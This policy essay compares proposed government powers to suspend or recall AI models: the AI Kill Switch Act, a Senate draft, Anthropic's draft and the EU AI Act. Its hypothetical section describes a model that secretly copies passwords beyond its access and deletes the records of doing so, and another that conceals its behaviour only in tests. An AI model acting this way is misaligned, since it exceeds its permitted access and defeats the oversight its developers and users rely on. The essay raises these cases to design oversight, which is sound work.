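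The next month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. Labs would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The proposal is still an outline, not a bill. The waiting period is its most unusual part because it would apply without an official having to decide that a particular model was dangerous, though someone would still have to decide which models were "much stronger".

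The EU already has such a power in law. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task. A company that ignores the request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can first hold talks with the company, demand documents, and test the model itself. The Act sets a stricter test for requiring safety measures, which needs a "serious and substantiated concern" about a risk at EU level, than for a recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate. The Commission does not seem to have recalled or restricted a model in the four months since its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, but that is too short a time to call the power dormant.

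### Seven features compared

The last column rates the evidence, mostly from older powers, that each feature affects whether officials act.

| Feature | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Homeland Security Secretary | Government, with courts involved | Judge, at Commerce's request | European Commission | Mixed |
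| Proof and review | Incident has occurred; court review afterwards | Model is unsafe; details unsettled | Imminent catastrophic risk; court decides first | Recall is necessary and appropriate; court review afterwards | Moderate |
| Graduated steps | Suspend some uses, then shut down | Demand proof, audit, then block | Evaluate, then seek a court order | Talks, safety measures, restriction, recall | Moderate |
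| Trigger | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Discretion | Moderate, from few cases |
| Bystander cost | Order must be proportionate | Unsettled | Judge must consider it | Recall must be appropriate | Fairly strong |
| Independent evidence | Subpoenas and investigations | Government auditors | Evaluators who certify themselves | Commission can test the model | Moderate |
| Easier substitute | Export controls | Export controls | Export controls | National privacy laws | Fairly strong |

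The evidence that harm to bystanders deters the use of strong powers is among the strongest because decision-makers have given it as a reason, as in the HSBC and Google search cases. Anthropic's draft would write this concern into law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, told Hashim's readers that he thought the draft should also require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. That omission may matter less than he suggests, since a judge would have to assess the danger anyway to decide whether it was imminent and catastrophic. But listing only the harm of shutting the model down would still encourage caution about a shutdown.

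There is also good evidence that officials use a substitute when the purpose-made power is awkward to use. British ministers did so during the pandemic, and Swiss officials did so with Credit Suisse. Cimino said that Anthropic's draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. Given the choice, most officials will probably send a letter that takes effect the same day rather than try to persuade a sceptical judge.

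Access to evidence matters, but it doesn't guarantee action. California suspended Cruise soon after obtaining the full video, but the EPA held back for months even though it had the Flint lead readings. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate negotiators were divided over who would test the models. Senator Maria Cantwell wanted government laboratories to do it.

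Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to be licensed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July, would require licences and set standards for evaluators. That difference could affect an emergency decision a good deal, because the evaluator might be the government's main source of information from inside a lab.

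OSHA's reluctance to act on diacetyl is moderate evidence that the burden of proof affects whether emergency powers are used, although the agency kept issuing emergency standards after its early court defeats. The evidence that it matters who decides is more mixed. New leaders at MSHA and the Department of Energy began using old powers, so an official's own incentives clearly matter. But in the pandemic, requiring more approvals had no clear effect on how quickly governments declared an emergency.

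Graduated steps have some support from banking, where the OCC capped TD Bank's assets although it would not revoke the bank's charter. But direct tests of the theory behind graduated steps found only weak effects. Mandatory triggers made bank regulators act, but often too late. Prosecutors have also been able to avoid the mandatory hearing on a bank's charter by choosing a different charge. None of the four AI powers includes such a trigger, so an official could receive clear evidence of danger and lawfully do nothing.

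### A model that hides its actions

A hypothetical model has 50 million users, including hospitals and banks. Three customers discover that when it works on software for hours, it sometimes copies passwords it was not given and deletes the records of doing so. Nobody has died, and the damage so far is about $3 million. The company calls the behavior a training fault that it can fix within a month.

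Under the Kill Switch Act, this could justify an order immediately. The damage is far below $100 million, but a model hiding its actions from a monitoring system counts as an incident however little harm it does. The Secretary could suspend only long-running software tasks and let people keep using the model for everything else.

The first delay would probably come before officials learned of the incident. The company would have 15 days to report it after becoming aware of it, and its lawyers might argue that deleting records was an ordinary bug rather than concealment. Customers could go to officials directly, as Amazon did in June. After that, action would depend mainly on the Secretary's willingness to use the powers. The company would warn about disruption to hospitals, and nobody could blame the Secretary for a death that had not happened. The Secretary could wait for the company's fix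 without breaching any duty, much as the NRC waited for Davis-Besse to shut down on a date its operator preferred.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government would probably stall earlier. Cimino said the draft's risk threshold came from California law, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Stolen passwords could lead to harm on that scale, but the Commerce Department would have to prove the danger was imminent. The company's experts would point to $3 million of damage and a fix that was on its way. Government lawyers might well advise against a case they could lose, and the model would stay in use while they looked for more proof.

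The comparison changes if the warning signs are different.

| Warning sign | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Model hides its actions in real use | Order possible within a day | Probably stalls over proof |
| Model hides its actions, but only in tests | No order possible | Probably stalls over proof |
| Tests show that it can help build a biological weapon and its safeguards fail | No order possible | Judge could block it |

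In the third case, nothing has happened outside a test, so the Secretary of Homeland Security would have no power to act. But Anthropic's draft is meant to cover models with dangerous capabilities and inadequate safeguards, and a judge could block such a model before anyone used it. Neither power clearly covers all three cases, and in the second case the government would probably have to rely on persuasion or export controls.

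How quickly a judge could act also matters. Cimino compared the draft to how courts can handle urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Mowshowitz points out that the workplace law lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer is notified. He thinks the same approach for AI would mean taking the model down first and arguing later, which he favours. If a revised bill allowed this on modest evidence, the Commerce Department might get an order in the first case within a day or two.

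### How AI differs from the older cases

AI systems can do harm faster than most of the things regulators have had to stop. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days. If a company learned of a similar attack as it began and took the full 15 days to report it, officials would hear about it 12 days after it ended. An order could still prevent a second attack. Speed also strengthens the case for a pause while officials investigate, since a test result that takes a month could come too late.

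But companies can also restart a model quickly. Fable 5 was available again a day after the Commerce Department lifted its controls, whereas Davis-Besse needed two years of repairs and inspections before it could restart. A mistaken three-day pause would therefore usually cost much less than a mistaken order to close a factory, provided officials actually lifted it after three days.

Stopping a model also becomes more disruptive as more people come to depend on it. Losing Fable in June caused most users little disruption. A year later, hospitals and banks might have built a similar model into hundreds of systems, and rival developers might lack the computing power to serve everyone who needed to switch. An order is therefore least disruptive just after release, when officials know least about the model. This is a good reason to test models before release, so that officials have evidence while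 a model is still easy to stop.

Copied models are harder to shut down. The Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, and those companies can turn the model off. But if a company has published the model's weights, or someone has stolen them, other people can keep running copies. Lieu's argument for urgency concerned models with private weights, which his bill could stop. An order against a freely copied model might prevent so little harm that officials would be right not to issue it.

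Regulators of mines and power plants seldom had to worry about helping a foreign rival. An official asked to withdraw the country's best AI model would find it hard to believe Thune's claim, reported by Ya Libnan, that Congress could set limits on AI without harming America's ability to "stay ahead in the AI race". Rivalry therefore probably makes officials slower to act against accidents, and might discourage an order that would be worthwhile on safety grounds alone. It probably also makes them quicker to act against foreign access, since the official reason for the June order was the risk that foreign intelligence services would use the models.

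### The risk of misuse

The best argument against these powers is that the government has already misused similar ones. It labelled Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain after a contract dispute, and a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that, before the ruling, some officials were removing Anthropic's models from government while others were trying to give agencies more access to them. The officials seeking wider access are unlikely to have regarded the models as a serious danger.

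In an analysis of how an AI bill might affect free speech, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the administration had given no public explanation for the June shutdown. The concern about speech is reasonable because millions of people use these models to find information and to write. A government that can switch a model off could also demand that the company change what the model tells users. A company facing the loss of its main product might agree to almost anything without an order, and nothing would appear in the public record.

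An official who wanted to punish a company could probably find grounds in the wording of the Kill Switch Act. One of its examples of a loss of control is a model "behaving contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes context, and AI models often fail to follow instructions. If the Pentagon were operating a model that refused to select targets because its developer had trained it to refuse, an official might argue that this was a loss of control. A court would probably disagree, because the developer had intended the refusal, but the model could be offline for months before the court ruled. The bill could therefore be used against a harmless model that officials dislike, even though it doesn't cover a model that they have seen behave dangerously only in tests.

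The proposal's safeguards are modest. The two officials whom the Secretary must consult serve the same president and have no veto. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would get an answer within five days, the same timetable as in emergency aviation cases. But a pilot's request goes to a separate board, while the company's would go back to the Secretary who issued the order. If the Secretary didn't reply, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to a federal appeals court, which would have no deadline for ruling.

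Mowshowitz takes the risk of misuse seriously but thinks it counts in favour of a formal power. Officials can already take a model down, as they did in June, and he argues that a proper procedure followed by a quick court challenge would be better than improvising. He is right that rejecting the bills would leave export controls in place, but so would passing one. Officials acting in good faith might prefer the new procedure, but others could choose whichever route had fewer safeguards. A new power would reduce misuse only if Congress also limited the old one, for example by requiring officials to use the new procedure whenever an export order would in effect remove a model from public use.

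If the new power did not cover a real danger, such as a model that had failed only in tests, that limit would stop officials from filling the gap with the tool they use now. Congress would therefore have to widen the new power as it narrowed the existing one.

### Changes to the design

Some changes would reduce missed dangers, needless orders, or both, without increasing either. Others would reduce one but increase the other. Little direct evidence exists on how any of these changes would work for AI, so most of these judgements rest on the older cases.

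| Change | Missed dangers | Needless orders |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller first steps | Fewer | Less harmful, perhaps more frequent |
| Drills | Fewer | Less harmful |
| Published reasons for not acting | Fewer | Perhaps slightly more |
| Expiry dates | Perhaps more | Shorter |
| Continuity plans | Fewer | Less harmful, perhaps more frequent |
| Fast, independent review after the order | Fewer than if a judge must approve first | Fewer than with slow review |

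*Smaller first steps* would probably help most in the hypothetical case above. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model's behaviour leads to a $20 billion disaster. Shutting it down for a month would cost $500 million and prevent $200 million of expected harm, so an official with only that power should leave the model running. Suspending only the long-running software tasks might cost $20 million and remove 80 percent of the danger, preventing $160 million of expected harm, so an official who also had that option should use it. The Kill Switch Act already allows smaller steps after an incident. Extending the mildest ones to a "credible risk" would cover warning signs from tests, but it would also give officials more chances to interfere.

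Drills would show whether a company can stop a model. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain this ability, but a written procedure can fail in practice, as parts of Credit Suisse's recovery plan did. A company could practise by moving a small share of its customers to an older model for an hour, and officials could practise deciding on incomplete evidence. Nobody has shown that drills make regulators more willing to act, but an official who has seen a shutdown work should worry less about causing chaos.

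*Continuity plans* would give hospitals and other essential users a fallback. This would make justified orders easier to issue and reduce the harm from mistaken ones. It would also lower the political risk of misuse, since fewer voters would notice the loss of a model replaced within the hour. The plans should therefore come with other safeguards.

*Published reasons for not acting* would address a serious gap in the Kill Switch Act. The Secretary would have to report to Congress after issuing an order but not after deciding against one, and information that companies submitted would be exempt from public records laws. If companies reported 40 incidents and the Secretary acted on none of them, the public might never find out. A regular count of reports, warnings and orders, with brief reasons, would show whether officials were neglecting the power or had not needed it. Details that might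 help attackers could be published later. Officials might issue a weak order to avoid explaining why they had not acted, so they should have to publish reasons for orders as well.

The government has not been open even about its milder arrangements. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right have asked it to publish its terms for reviewing new models, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued for related records, IAPP reported.

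*Expiry dates* mainly protect against needless orders. The Kill Switch Act sets no limit on how long an order can last. If orders lapsed after, say, 14 days, a mistaken order would do less damage, but a dangerous model might return before anyone had fixed it. Letting officials renew their own orders would solve that problem but weaken the safeguard, as the Department of Energy's repeated orders for power plants show. A better rule would require a judge to approve each extension, with more evidence needed each time. Officials could then act on limited evidence at first, but would have to find out whether they were right while the order was in force.

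*Fast review after the order* would fit well with this. If a judge must approve an order first, a dangerous model stays in use while lawyers prepare the case. If review comes a year later, a mistaken order could ruin a company. A court or an independent panel could instead hear the company within two or three days of the order and rule within a week. The reviewers would need their own technical staff, or they would have to choose between the government's experts and the company's. Even then, review might change little, as with the first appeals against emergency aviation orders.

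Other proposals reduce one error but increase the other. A lower burden of proof or a mandatory trigger based on early warning signs would lead officials to stop more dangerous models but also more safe ones. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would lead them to stop fewer of both. Better independent evidence is the clearest exception, because testers who answer to neither the company nor the White House could tell a reluctant official that a danger was real, or a hostile official that it was not. Evaluators who certify themselves and compete for the company's business would be poorly placed to do either.
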